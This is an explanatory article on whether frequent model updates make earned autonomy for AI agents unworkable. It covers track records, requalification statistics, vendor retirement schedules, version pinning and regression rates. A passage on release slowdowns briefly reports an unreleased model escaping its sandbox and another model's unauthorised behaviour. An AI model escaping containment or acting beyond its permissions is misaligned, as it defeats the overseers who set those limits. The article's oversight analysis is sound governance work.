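# Do Frequent Model Updates Make Earned Autonomy for AI Agents Unworkable?

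## How AI agents earn autonomy and what a model update changes

An AI agent is software that pursues a task by using tools to take actions such as running code, editing files, changing a hotel booking or replying to a customer. The organisation that puts the agent to work, its deployer, must decide how much the agent may do before a person checks it. An obvious policy is earned autonomy, in which people review everything a new agent does and log the outcomes, and the deployer reviews less as good outcomes accumulate. The log is the agent's track record.

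Model vendors, the companies that train and supply the AI models inside agents, release new versions every few months and withdraw old ones. After a swap, the agent keeps its name, job and permissions, but its track record comes from a system that no longer runs. Somebody has to decide whether the updated agent keeps the autonomy its predecessor had. Requalification is the work of showing that it should. If requalification takes about as long as a model version stays in use, earned autonomy is hardly worth having, because the agent would lose its old level of autonomy again soon after regaining it.

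### The model and the harness

An agent's harness is everything in it except the model. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and counts as harness the prompts, the tools and their descriptions, the computing environment, and the code that runs the loop. Suppose an agent is cleaning up a customer database, which the model can reach only through the harness. The harness sends the model its instructions and a list of tools, and the model returns a request to delete a duplicate entry. The harness checks the request against the agent's permissions, then either carries it out or holds it for a person to review. It passes the result back to the model, which proposes the next step.

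*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes two parts of the harness that limit what an agent can do. A sandbox sets a boundary that the agent cannot cross, and permissions determine which actions inside that boundary the agent may take without asking. Granting an agent autonomy mostly means changing its permissions, so the grant is part of the harness. The good behaviour that justified the grant came from the harness and the model together; Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, likewise treats a test of an agent as a test of both. Replacing the model therefore leaves the grant unchanged, even though the track record that justified it depended partly on the old model.

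The division is imperfect because developers train some models with a particular harness. This is one reason *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* recommends that a harness description name the model version that goes with it. A model version here means one fixed set of weights (the numbers that training produces), which vendors usually sell under a dated name.

### Five levels of autonomy

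Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They sort agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To show that these are real alternatives, they vary only the role and keep the model, tools, computer and request the same. In each case, the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

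When the user is an operator, they plan and do the research, while the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on demand. A collaborator plans with the agent, splits the tasks with it and can take over any of its work. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and works for long stretches, stopping to ask for preferences and direction. The user can comment and request changes but may be unable to take control. An approver only allows or refuses actions the agent proposes, and an observer watches.

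Since the model is the same throughout, the level is a design decision and does not follow from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before each step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple, well-bounded job. So a better model does not determine which level the updated agent should have, even if every benchmark score went up. Feng and colleagues propose that a third party certify an agent's level. Earned autonomy adds a rule that moves an agent between levels based on its track record.

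### A promotion scheme in detail

*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) contains one of the most explicit rules of this kind. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Tom Sato, of the Japanese company MyAuberge, wrote it alone. Sato intends it to become a standard, but the IETF has not adopted it, so it has no authority and deserves attention only as a worked-out design. In June 2026, the IETF's status page listed the draft as an individual document outside any publication stream. The September version expires in March 2027.

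The scheme is based on a log that the agent cannot alter. A separate enforcement component checks each action against the deployer's policy, permits or refuses it, and signs the log entry. The system uses these entries to compute five scores between 0 and 1, each of which starts at 0.5 for a new agent.

| Score | What it measures | Default half-life without activity | Default weight in the combined score |
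|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches what the policy check then permits | 60 days | 0.30 |
| Judgment | Whether the agent asks for human help at the right moments | 45 days | 0.25 |
| Effectiveness | How many sessions reach their declared goal | 30 days | 0.20 |
| Precision | How rarely the agent undoes its own actions | 30 days | 0.15 |
| Adaptability | Whether the agent changes course after a refusal | 45 days | 0.10 |

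An agent that declares a confidence of 0.80 or more in an action, and then meets a refusal, takes a strongly negative mark for self-assessment. (A permitted action can still be a wrong one, so this score tracks knowledge of the rules more than correctness.) Judgment depends on what the human did with a request for help. If the human stopped the session, the agent gains a lot, because it flagged something harmful; if the human approved within 30 seconds, it loses a little, because the question was probably trivial. Precision has a formula:

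$$\text{precision} = 1 - \min\left(1, \frac{r}{0.05}\right)$$

where $r$ is the share of the agent's actions that reverse earlier ones. An agent that reverses 2% of its actions scores 0.6, and one that reverses 5% or more scores zero.

Promotion requires all five scores to reach the deployer's thresholds, each based on at least 20 sessions. No score may be declining, and the last 30 days must be free of strongly negative marks. The system then recommends raising the agent's ceiling of authority by one step on a three-point scale. A human must approve every increase, and Sato does not let deployers turn that requirement off. Deployers may automate the least urgent reductions in authority, but a person must still approve the more urgent ones.

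Scores also fade without new evidence, and must move at least halfway back to the 0.5 baseline after one half-life. In Sato's worked example, a travel-booking agent starts with a ceiling of 2. After ten sessions its combined score is 0.79, but it has too few sessions for promotion. After 30 sessions, 26 of which reached their goal, the combined score is 0.87, and a human approves a rise to 3. The agent then sits idle for 45 days. Its judgment score falls from 0.88 to 0.69 and its combined score to 0.71, but it keeps its ceiling of 3 because fading reduces an agent's authority only if a score crosses a threshold. The figures are illustrative, and not all of them follow from the draft's defaults. For example, the agent reverses one of 47 actions in the first ten sessions, which gives a precision of about 0.57 under the formula, but Sato lists 0.90.

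Suppose the deployer replaces the model the day after the promotion. Sato attaches the scores to the agent's identity, an entry in a registry, and lists four events that trigger a new calculation: the end of a session, decay, a change of scoring parameters, and a rebuild of the record from the log. A change of model does not trigger one, so the updated agent would start work with a record of 30 good sessions and the highest ceiling on the scale, and any decline would show only as new sessions went wrong. Decay does not help if the agent works every day through the swap, because it applies only after inactivity.

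Under the scheme, an agent that obtains a new identity loses its history. An updated agent therefore keeps its whole record if an administrator registers it as the old agent and starts with none if it is registered as a new one. In neither case does anyone check how the new model behaves. Sato warns that a high score may not carry over to a new domain or a new set of policies, and recommends separate records for different kinds of work, but this does not address a change in the agent itself. The long half-life for self-assessment also rests on the premise that self-assessment is "a stable property of an agent's design", and a new model changes that design.

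Sato introduces the scheme by comparing an agent to a new employee who starts with limited authority and earns more. The comparison works well until the agent's model is updated, because the new model, unlike a promoted employee, did not do the work that earned the authority.

### How people extend autonomy in practice

Most people who give agents more freedom do so less formally than this. The best evidence on what they do is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from start to stop). They seem to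 have moved from checking each step to watching the agent and stepping in. Part of the rise in sessions without individual approvals may only reflect users changing a setting, since Claude Code at that time required approval of every action by default.

Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew smoothly through several model releases, and these data show no sign that trust started over when a new model came out. Anthropic takes the smoothness as a sign that capability alone did not drive the trend, and that users' growing trust may have been part of it. If so, users' trust was in the product, and it carried over from one model to the next without a pause.

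This evidence is only suggestive. The curve describes the longest one in a thousand turns, while the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. It also pools a fast-changing group of users and does not follow any single user across a release. A more capable model could have lengthened turns while wary users shortened them, and the pooled data would not separate the two effects. It is also not clear that users were wrong to carry on as before. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

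Anthropic has since changed how much autonomy Claude Code starts with. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from August 14, 2026, new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions run in a mode where an automated check replaces the user's approval, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. The agent therefore gets this freedom before it has done any work for that user. Anthropic justifies the change partly by the finding that users had been approving 97% of permission requests, many of them probably by reflex. That is a problem for earned autonomy too, because a log full of approvals is weak evidence of reliability if hardly anyone was judging the actions.

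Firms look less settled than individual programmers. The technology news site VentureBeat surveys its readers on whether their organisations let agents change live systems on the strength of automated tests, with no human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), published in October, reports the August results. Among organisations that deploy autonomous agents, 32% already allowed this for certain low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were building towards it. The total of 56% was down from 75% in July, while the share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

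Such a large swing in one month may partly reflect sampling, since the two waves reached different, self-selected groups of people (140 in August). But there was also a fall among final purchasing decision-makers alone, from 88% to 61%. Failures that testing missed may help to explain the caution. Of the respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% had seen an agent or AI feature pass its tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year.

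A larger survey suggests that AI already does a lot of work unsupervised. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports answers from 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. More than half said their teams' AI systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. These answers reflect what managers believe about their own teams, and they cover chatbots and older kinds of automation as well as agents. Companies may also give this permission to systems that have no track record. Of the managers surveyed, 87% wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI.

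### Three kinds of update

How hard the decision about an updated agent is depends a good deal on how the new model arrived.

A deployer that chooses to upgrade, for better results or a lower price, sets the date, can run the new version beside the old one for as long as it likes, and can go back. Chosen upgrades are common and often disappoint. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports an October survey by VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a live AI system in the previous year while keeping the application around it. Of those respondents, 45% said either that performance dropped and the company had to rework the application, or that the company returned to the old model. The question covered AI systems in general, not only agents, but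 the result is a reason to re-examine an agent's autonomy before carrying it over to a new model.

A deployer can no longer roll back once the vendor retires the old version. Even a deployer that was content with that version must switch by the vendor's date. If requalification is unfinished by then, the deployer must either run the new version on trust or cut the agent's autonomy until it has the evidence. How much warning a deployer gets depends on how long versions last.

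The model can also change without any announcement. Some names that vendors offer point to whichever version is current, so the model can change while the deployer's code stays the same. Routers, which are software that picks a model for each request, have a similar effect. Marshall quotes the co-founder of one company that sells routers as saying that some customers no longer care which model they get. An agent built this way may have a long track record that combines the work of several models, with no record of how much each one did. The deployer cannot requalify the agent after a change it does not know about. The usual protection is to pin a version, which means calling one model version by its exact name so that it cannot change unnoticed. The deployer can then choose when to upgrade, until the vendor retires that version and forces a move.

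Deployers who know that the model has changed can respond in three ways. A full reset discards the agent's record, so the updated agent must earn every level of autonomy again. Delta requalification keeps the record and tests only what the update may have changed. Continuous recertification drops the fixed certificate and raises or lowers the agent's autonomy as evidence arrives.

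## How long a record takes to build and how long a model version lasts

Before choosing among these responses, a deployer should compare how long a model version takes to requalify (requalification time) with how long the deployer runs that version before replacing it (version life). If requalification takes a week and the version runs for a year, even a full reset takes away the agent's autonomy for only that week. If requalification takes longer than the version runs, the agent never gets its autonomy back.

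A deployer can estimate in advance how long requalification will take and how long a model version will last. Requalification time depends on how low a failure rate the deployer wants to demonstrate and how many cases its staff can review each day. A version's life depends on the vendor's retirement dates and how often the deployer chooses to upgrade.

### Counting failure-free cases

Suppose an agent gets each case wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that it handles $n$ cases in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. After a long enough clean run, the deployer can exclude a failure rate of $p$ or worse, because an agent that bad would rarely have managed it. The usual standard for "rarely" is 5%. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for $n$ gives

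$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Its 95% confidence means that an agent that fails at rate $p$ would pass the test only one time in 20. It does not mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how likely the agent was to be good before the test.

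The table shows how long an agent needs to build a record if it handles 40 cases a day and staff review every case. It also shows what share of a model version's life that takes up if the deployer runs the version for 180 days or for a year.

| Failure rate to exclude | Failure-free cases needed | Time at 40 cases a day | Share of a 180-day version life | Share of a 365-day version life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
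| 1% | 299 | 7.5 days | 4% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 75 days | 42% | 21% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 749 days | never finishes | never finishes |

So the same update schedule can make earned autonomy unworkable for one agent and do little harm to another. A deployer that only needs to rule out a 1% failure rate loses about a week per update. Ruling out a 0.01% rate would take more than two years of work without a failure, but the deployer will run each version for only six months.

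The time needed to build a record depends on the number of cases reviewed each day as much as on the target failure rate. At 4,000 reviewed cases a day, excluding a failure rate of 0.01% takes 7.5 days, the same time as excluding 1% at 40 a day. An agent that writes one briefing each morning needs 299 days to exclude even 1%. The lowest failure rate that a deployer can exclude within a version's life is about 3 divided by the number of cases it reviews in that time. The agent in the example handles 7,200 cases in 180 days, so the limit is about one failure in 2,400, and it reaches that limit on the day the version is replaced. If the deployer wants the agent to work autonomously for at least half of the version's life, the record must be complete within 90 days, and the limit is about one in 1,200.

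Some deployers work with far smaller samples. René Zander, who runs ten scheduled agents for his own business and for clients, describes his test in *The Next Model Shipped Before My Last One Finished Probation*. He replays 15 stored cases on a new model, then lets it do three scheduled runs whose outputs stay as drafts. By the formula, 15 clean cases rule out only failure rates above 18%, and three clean runs as well lower that bound to 15%. These figures somewhat understate the test's value, because he does not pick the cases at random. Seven of the 15 involve problems such as missing fields, conflicting instructions and tools that time out, so the set is good at catching the kinds of failure he already knows about. It gives little information about how often the new model will fail in ordinary use.

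### What makes the count longer

The figures above assume that nothing goes wrong during the test. If the deployer is willing to accept one failure, it needs the $n$ for which

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05$$

With one failure, the requirement for a failure rate of 0.1% is 4,742 cases. At 40 cases a day, this takes 119 days, or 66% of a 180-day version life, compared with 42% with no failures. Two failures raise the requirement to about 6,300 cases and 157 days. Three raise it to about 7,750 cases and 194 days, by which time the deployer has replaced the version.

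Good agents will often fail at least once during the test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the 0.1% the deployer wants to exclude, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 cases. A deployer should therefore decide how many failures it will tolerate before the test starts. If it plans for none, sees one and then extends the test to 4,742 cases, a bad agent gets a second chance to pass, and one that fails at exactly 0.1% would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

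The formula also treats every case as fresh evidence, and real cases often resemble each other. Forty customer emails in one day may include ten about the same delayed shipment, and an agent that handles one of them well will probably handle the rest well too. Survey statisticians correct for this by converting the number of cases into a smaller effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

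where $m$ is the size of each group of similar cases and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With groups of ten and a modest correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8. Excluding a failure rate of 0.1% then takes about 8,400 cases, or 210 days at 40 a day. A correlation that few deployers would think to measure is enough to push requalification past the end of a 180-day version life.

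Reviewers also miss some of the agent's failures. If they catch only half, the deployer needs twice as many apparently clean cases, which takes 150 days instead of 75. The 97% approval rate among Claude Code users suggests this is a concern for logs built from routine approvals.

An agent can also have a low overall failure rate but fail often on the cases that matter most. Suppose one case in 100 is an unusually large refund, and the deployer wants to exclude a 1% failure rate on those refunds. It needs 299 of them, and two arrive every five days on average, so the test takes about 748 days. Rare disasters are even harder to test for. An agent that deletes live data once in 10,000 cases has a 74% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a deletion. If the deployer then lets it work unreviewed for the remaining 105 days of a 180-day version life, it handles another 4,200 cases, with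 a 34% chance of at least one deletion.

No realistic review period would catch a failure that rare at this volume. The deployer would do better to deny the agent permission to delete live data, or to require a person's approval for that one action. These limits are part of the harness, so they still hold after the model changes. They also shorten requalification, because the record no longer has to cover the worst outcomes.

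### How long vendors keep a version running

The example assumes 180 days, but vendors' actual schedules vary widely around that figure. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It also lists an earliest retirement date for each current model, which is a year after release for the models whose release dates are easy to check. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026, and will not retire it before May 28, 2027.

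OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as those built for its Codex programming agent. It may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, and it reserves the right to give less notice for any model for safety or compliance reasons.

Google sells its Gemini models through two channels with different rules. On its cloud platform for businesses, it publishes a retirement date with each stable version. In 2025, Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* gave Gemini 2.5 Pro exactly one year, to June 17, 2026, and Google Cloud later extended this to October 16. The Gemini API, offered directly to developers, has changed much faster in recent months. Google's release notes record the changes up to mid-October 2026, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, an aggregator's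 copy of those notes, covers the weeks since.

| Version | Start | End | Days available | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 5, 2025 | Aug 5, 2026 | 365 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 29, 2025 | Nov 30, 2026 | 427 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 1, 2025 | Jan 22, 2027 | 447 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 14, 2025 | Jan 14, 2027 | 640 | 92 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 | Dec 11, 2026 | 491 | 183 |
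| GPT-5.1 | Nov 13, 2025 | Apr 1, 2027 | 504 | 182 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Gemini API) | Jun 17, 2025 | Dec 1, 2026 | 532 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Gemini API) | May 19, 2026 | Oct 8, 2026 | 142 | none in the release notes |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Gemini API) | Aug 13, 2026 | Oct 8, 2026 | 56 | none in the release notes |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Gemini API) | Oct 13, 2026 | Dec 15, 2026 | 63 | 14 |

The start dates for the Claude and GPT models come from their dated version names, which can precede public release by a few weeks. Even so, each of these models stays available for about a year or longer, long enough for the agent in the example to rule out a failure rate of 0.1% and then work autonomously for months. The three newer Gemini versions have shorter lifespans. Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted 56 days, enough for 2,240 cases at 40 a day, so a deployer working at that pace could not have finished a 2,995-case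 test on it. Google had launched it with an introductory price that was to run until December 31.

Notice periods have been less dependable than lifetimes. Anthropic gave users of Claude Opus 3 more than six months in 2025, but its six retirement notices since December 2025 have all allowed between 60 and 62 days. OpenAI announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months ahead, half the notice it promises for generally available models, and gave no reason. A deployer that waits for a 60-day notice before it starts to requalify can review 2,400 cases in those 60 days. If it finds no failures, it can rule out a failure rate above about one in 800, but not one as low as one in 1,000.

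AI companies release new versions much more often than they retire old ones. Judging by Anthropic's earliest retirement dates, which are each a year after release, the company released Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, Opus 4.7 on April 16, Opus 4.8 on May 28, Opus 5 on July 24 and Opus 5.5 on September 22. That is a new Opus every 57 days on average, alongside new Fable, Sonnet and Haiku models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November, and now directs users of both to GPT-6 models. Google released Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash between May 19 and September 2, 2026, the last three within six weeks, and then four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

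The common complaint that models change every few months therefore conflates how often new versions are released with how long each one stays available. A deployer that adopts every Opus release uses each version for about 57 days, while one that keeps each version as long as Anthropic allows can use it for at least a year. Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI face pressure to requalify mostly because they want to upgrade, but Google has determined how soon users of recent Gemini models through the developer API must change versions.

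### What a pinned version guarantees

Pinning lets a deployer use that year. With Anthropic, a pinned name reaches the same version until that version is retired, after which requests fail with an error. The agent then stops working, which is a nuisance, but the deployer learns of the change at once, and no unexamined model replaces the old one.

Google handles retirement differently on the Gemini API, by redirecting requests to another model. By October 8, 2026, it was sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from December 15 it will send requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon. Google tells customers that existing integrations will keep running, even though their code still names the old version. It also says that Carbon can spend longer reasoning on complex tasks, which raises costs and delays, and advises customers to check their timeouts before the switch.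 An agent pinned to Argon will therefore keep its permissions and its record while a different model does the work, unless someone reads the notice in the two weeks Google allows. On Google's cloud platform, a request for a retired model typically returns an error, according to Google Cloud's *model versions*.

Retirement dates vary by channel for other vendors' models as well, so a deployer needs the dates for the service it pays for. Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's cloud platform set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate. The tracking page *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* recorded that Microsoft scheduled standard deployments of GPT-4o to upgrade automatically from March 9, 2026, and to retire on March 31. OpenAI itself will serve GPT-4o until January 2027. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that resells access to models, emails customers 14 days before a retirement,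 though it may adjust this for Anthropic and OpenAI models to match those companies' schedules.

Even when a model's name stays the same, it may not identify the model that did the work. Zander points out that Claude Fable 5 can pass some requests to Opus 4.8 when they trigger its safeguards, so his test log records which model returned each answer. Without that field, Fable 5's track record would include answers from Opus 4.8.

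When a vendor supplies the harness, the rest of the agent can also change even if the customer pins the model. In September 2026, Google released a new version of Antigravity, an agent it runs for customers on its own servers. Google renamed the agent's file tools and replaced full-file rewrites with edits to selected lines. It shut down the old version 18 days after the release. OpenAI set November 30 as the shutdown date for its Agent Builder, stored prompts and Evals dashboard. Customers who had kept their tests in the dashboard had to move them to other software to keep using them for requalification.

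### Whether releases are slowing down

Longer gaps between releases would ease the problem, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported delays. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, also cited early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability.

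The following month, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

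Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further, arguing for a slower pace across the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that would include speed limits on AI development, and announces that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as adding that the company delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A commenter on that post asked whether the company might simply have reached a natural gap between training runs.

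The six-week delay helps deployers modestly. At 40 cases a day, it allows 1,680 more reviews, a little over half the number needed to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%. The delay applies to a model that Anthropic has not yet trained, so customers will notice it only later, if at all. The pause on general releases affects deployers more directly, because those on the newest version have nothing to upgrade to while it lasts.

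Slower releases might also make versions last longer by giving Anthropic less reason to retire old models, which it does to free computing capacity for new ones. But the release dates up to late November don't suggest that deployers can count on slower releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 three weeks before Amodei's essay, and Google released three Gemini 4 models that same month.

### Choosing when to update

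A deployer can keep each model version longer by skipping releases. The next table applies the average interval between Opus models in 2026 to the agent that needs 75 days to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%. It assumes that staff review all of the agent's work until it requalifies.

| Upgrade policy | Version life | Share of that time spent requalifying |
|---|---|---|
| Every release | 57 days | never finishes |
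| Every second release | 115 days | 65% |
| Every fourth release | 229 days | 33% |
| Once a year | 365 days | 21% |

Running two versions side by side can reduce the lost autonomy further, even to nothing. The old version keeps its autonomy and does the real work, while the new one handles the same cases in shadow mode, where the harness records its actions but does not carry them out. Staff review those actions, and the deployer switches over only when the new version has passed. No autonomy is lost if requalification fits between the release of the new version and the retirement of the old one.

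Suppose a deployer has used Opus 4.6 since February 2026 and skipped the next three releases. It starts reviewing Opus 5.5 in shadow mode on October 1 and finishes 75 days later, on December 15. Anthropic has promised to keep Opus 4.6 until at least February 5, 2027, 52 days after the review ends, so the agent keeps its autonomy throughout. One failure would extend the test to 119 days, which still meets the February 5 deadline, but a second would extend it to 157 days, about a month too long. After the switch, the deployer can run Opus 5.5 until at least September 22, 2027, provided that it begins requalifying a successor by July 9.

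Batches of similar cases could use up the margin too. A deployer that waited for the vendor to force the move would have had even less margin. Anthropic's recommended replacement for Sonnet 4.5 was Sonnet 5.5, which, judging by its earliest retirement date, came out on September 28, 2026. Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, so the two overlapped for 63 days. At 40 cases a day, a deployer could not have run enough cases on the recommended model to rule out a failure rate of 0.1% before it lost the old one. It could have done so by moving earlier to Sonnet 5, which had been out since June.

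In shadow mode, the deployer pays for two models, and its staff must judge what the new version would have done without seeing how a customer or database would have reacted. This is easy enough for a single refund decision but harder for a long task, where each step depends on the result of the previous one and the new version may take a different path from the old. A deployer can instead give the new version a share of the real work under full review, but at a half share it would handle 20 cases a day and need 150 days to rule out a 0.1% failure rate.

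Changing an agent's prompts, tools or permissions also changes the agent, so a deployer that alters something every few weeks may never build a full record on any one configuration. With fixed update windows, say in April and October, the deployer can save these changes for the same window as the model update and cover them all in one round of review. But if the updated agent then does worse, it is harder to tell which change was responsible. Urgent security fixes cannot wait for the next window, so the deployer needs a faster route for them, ideally one limited to changes that only restrict what the agent may do.

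All of these policies keep an agent on an older model for longer, which delays improvements. The success rate Anthropic reported for Claude Code on its staff's hardest tasks doubled in about four months of 2025, so a deployer that upgrades once a year may go without a large improvement for much of that year. If the older model makes more mistakes, the agent is also less safe, even if its record is long and well documented.

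The security argument for upgrading is less clear-cut. Both Anthropic and OpenAI describe their newer models as safer, and Anthropic warns that its "legacy" models no longer receive updates. If attackers find a way to manipulate such a model, the deployer must block the attack in the harness. But a newer model can also bring new problems, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra before release. How long a deployer should wait before upgrading depends partly on how often updates make an agent worse at things it used to do well, which has to be measured.

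Skipping releases also makes the eventual move larger. Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash on December 1, 2026, and customers who had stayed on the older model until then met several incompatible changes at once. Google had changed the checks on tool calls, replaced the setting that controls how much the model reasons, and removed both the randomness settings and the option of writing the start of the model's reply. Anthropic's API version of October 21, 2026 also rejects any request that includes randomness settings. A deployer that had relied on those settings to make its agent more predictable must now find another way to do so and test that change to the harness too.

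None of the three vendors' retirement policies includes the kind of long-term support that makers of operating systems sell, in which they maintain one version for a fixed number of years. OpenAI comes closest, since it may in some cases let customers reserve dedicated computing capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Customers must ask the sales team, and OpenAI does not publish a price or say how long the arrangement can last. Anthropic has committed to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make past models available again at some point, but it has not set a date.

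An assurance that a model will stay available is a poor basis for planning if it doesn't include a date. On September 18, 2026, Google restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users. It told those users that the models were not deprecated and that it would keep serving them "until further notice". Google announced the end of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash 45 days later, and began to redirect requests 29 days after that.

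The alternative is a model whose weights the deployer can download and run on its own machines. No vendor can retire that copy, so the deployer decides how long the version lasts. The deployer must also pay to run the model and defend it alone as it ages, and may have to accept a weaker model from the start. This is the only one of these arrangements that is sure to give a deployer with 40 cases a day the 749 days it needs to exclude a failure rate of 0.01%.

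## How much an agent's behaviour changes when its model is replaced

The better the old version's record predicts the new version's behaviour, the fewer fresh cases a deployer needs after an update. If the two behave almost identically, a short check is enough. Researchers have run older and newer models on the same tasks, with results ranging from near-identical behaviour to the loss of about half of the older model's correct answers.

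### How a better average can hide new failures

Suppose an old version handles 900 of 1,000 cases correctly and its replacement handles 930. The new version may have fixed 30 cases and broken none, or it may have fixed 70 and broken 40. The average cannot distinguish these, because

$$A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}} = \frac{g - b}{N}$$

where $A$ is the share of cases handled correctly, $N$ is the number of cases, $g$ counts the cases that only the new version gets right, and $b$ counts the cases that only the old version got right. The cases in $b$ are new failures, which researchers also call regressions or negative flips. Their number cannot exceed the new version's total failures (70 in the example), so a very accurate new version can have only a few of them relative to all its work.

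Under earned autonomy, though, a deployer stops reviewing the kinds of case that the old version handled well and keeps reviewing the kinds it got wrong. If the old version made no mistakes on some kind of refund, for example, people stop checking those refunds, and an update can only match that record or make it worse. Reviewers therefore see most of an update's improvements but miss most of its new failures.

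### Measured rates of new failures

Interest in the new failures that model updates introduce predates AI agents. Sheng and Lu (2026) recount in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* that computer-vision researchers were training models to avoid such failures in 2021. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared successive versions of ChatGPT and found that its behaviour had changed.

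The most current rates come from *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026). They kept the prompt fixed and changed only the model, which graded how relevant a passage was to a search query from 0 to 3. They counted a grade as correct if it exactly matched a human's. Each grade was a single judgment made without tools, so the study did not test agents, but many agents' work includes similar judgments.

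The table shows six updates under the simpler of the study's two prompts. The last two columns are approximate values calculated from the study's accuracy figures, averaged over its two test sets.

| Update | Accuracy, old → new | New failures, share of all cases | New version right where old was right | New version right where old was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 → 3.8 Flash | 48% → 49% | 2.3% | 95% | 6% |
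| Gemini 2.5 → 3.5 Flash | 43% → 50% | 4.8% | 89% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 → 3.5 Flash Lite | 53% → 58% | 5.7% | 89% | 23% |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 (8B) | 23% → 38% | 6.7% | 71% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) → 3 (8B) | 59% → 46% | 22.6% | 62% | 23% |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-5 mini | 58% → 37% | 28.0% | 52% | 17% |

Yu and colleagues describe the new-failure rates as shares of the older model's correct answers, but their accuracy figures fit only if the rates are shares of all cases. GPT-5 mini's accuracy was about 21 points lower than GPT-4o mini's, but losing 28% of the older model's correct answers would lower accuracy by at most 16 points.

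An old record would have been a poor guide to GPT-5 mini but a good one to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which got right 95% of the cases its predecessor got right and only 6% of the cases its predecessor got wrong. Even the lowest rate, 2.3%, is 23 times the 0.1% failure rate that the deployer in the earlier example wanted to rule out. That comparison is harsh, because models match the human grade only about half the time on this task, and an agent ready for autonomy would be doing work that is much easier for it.

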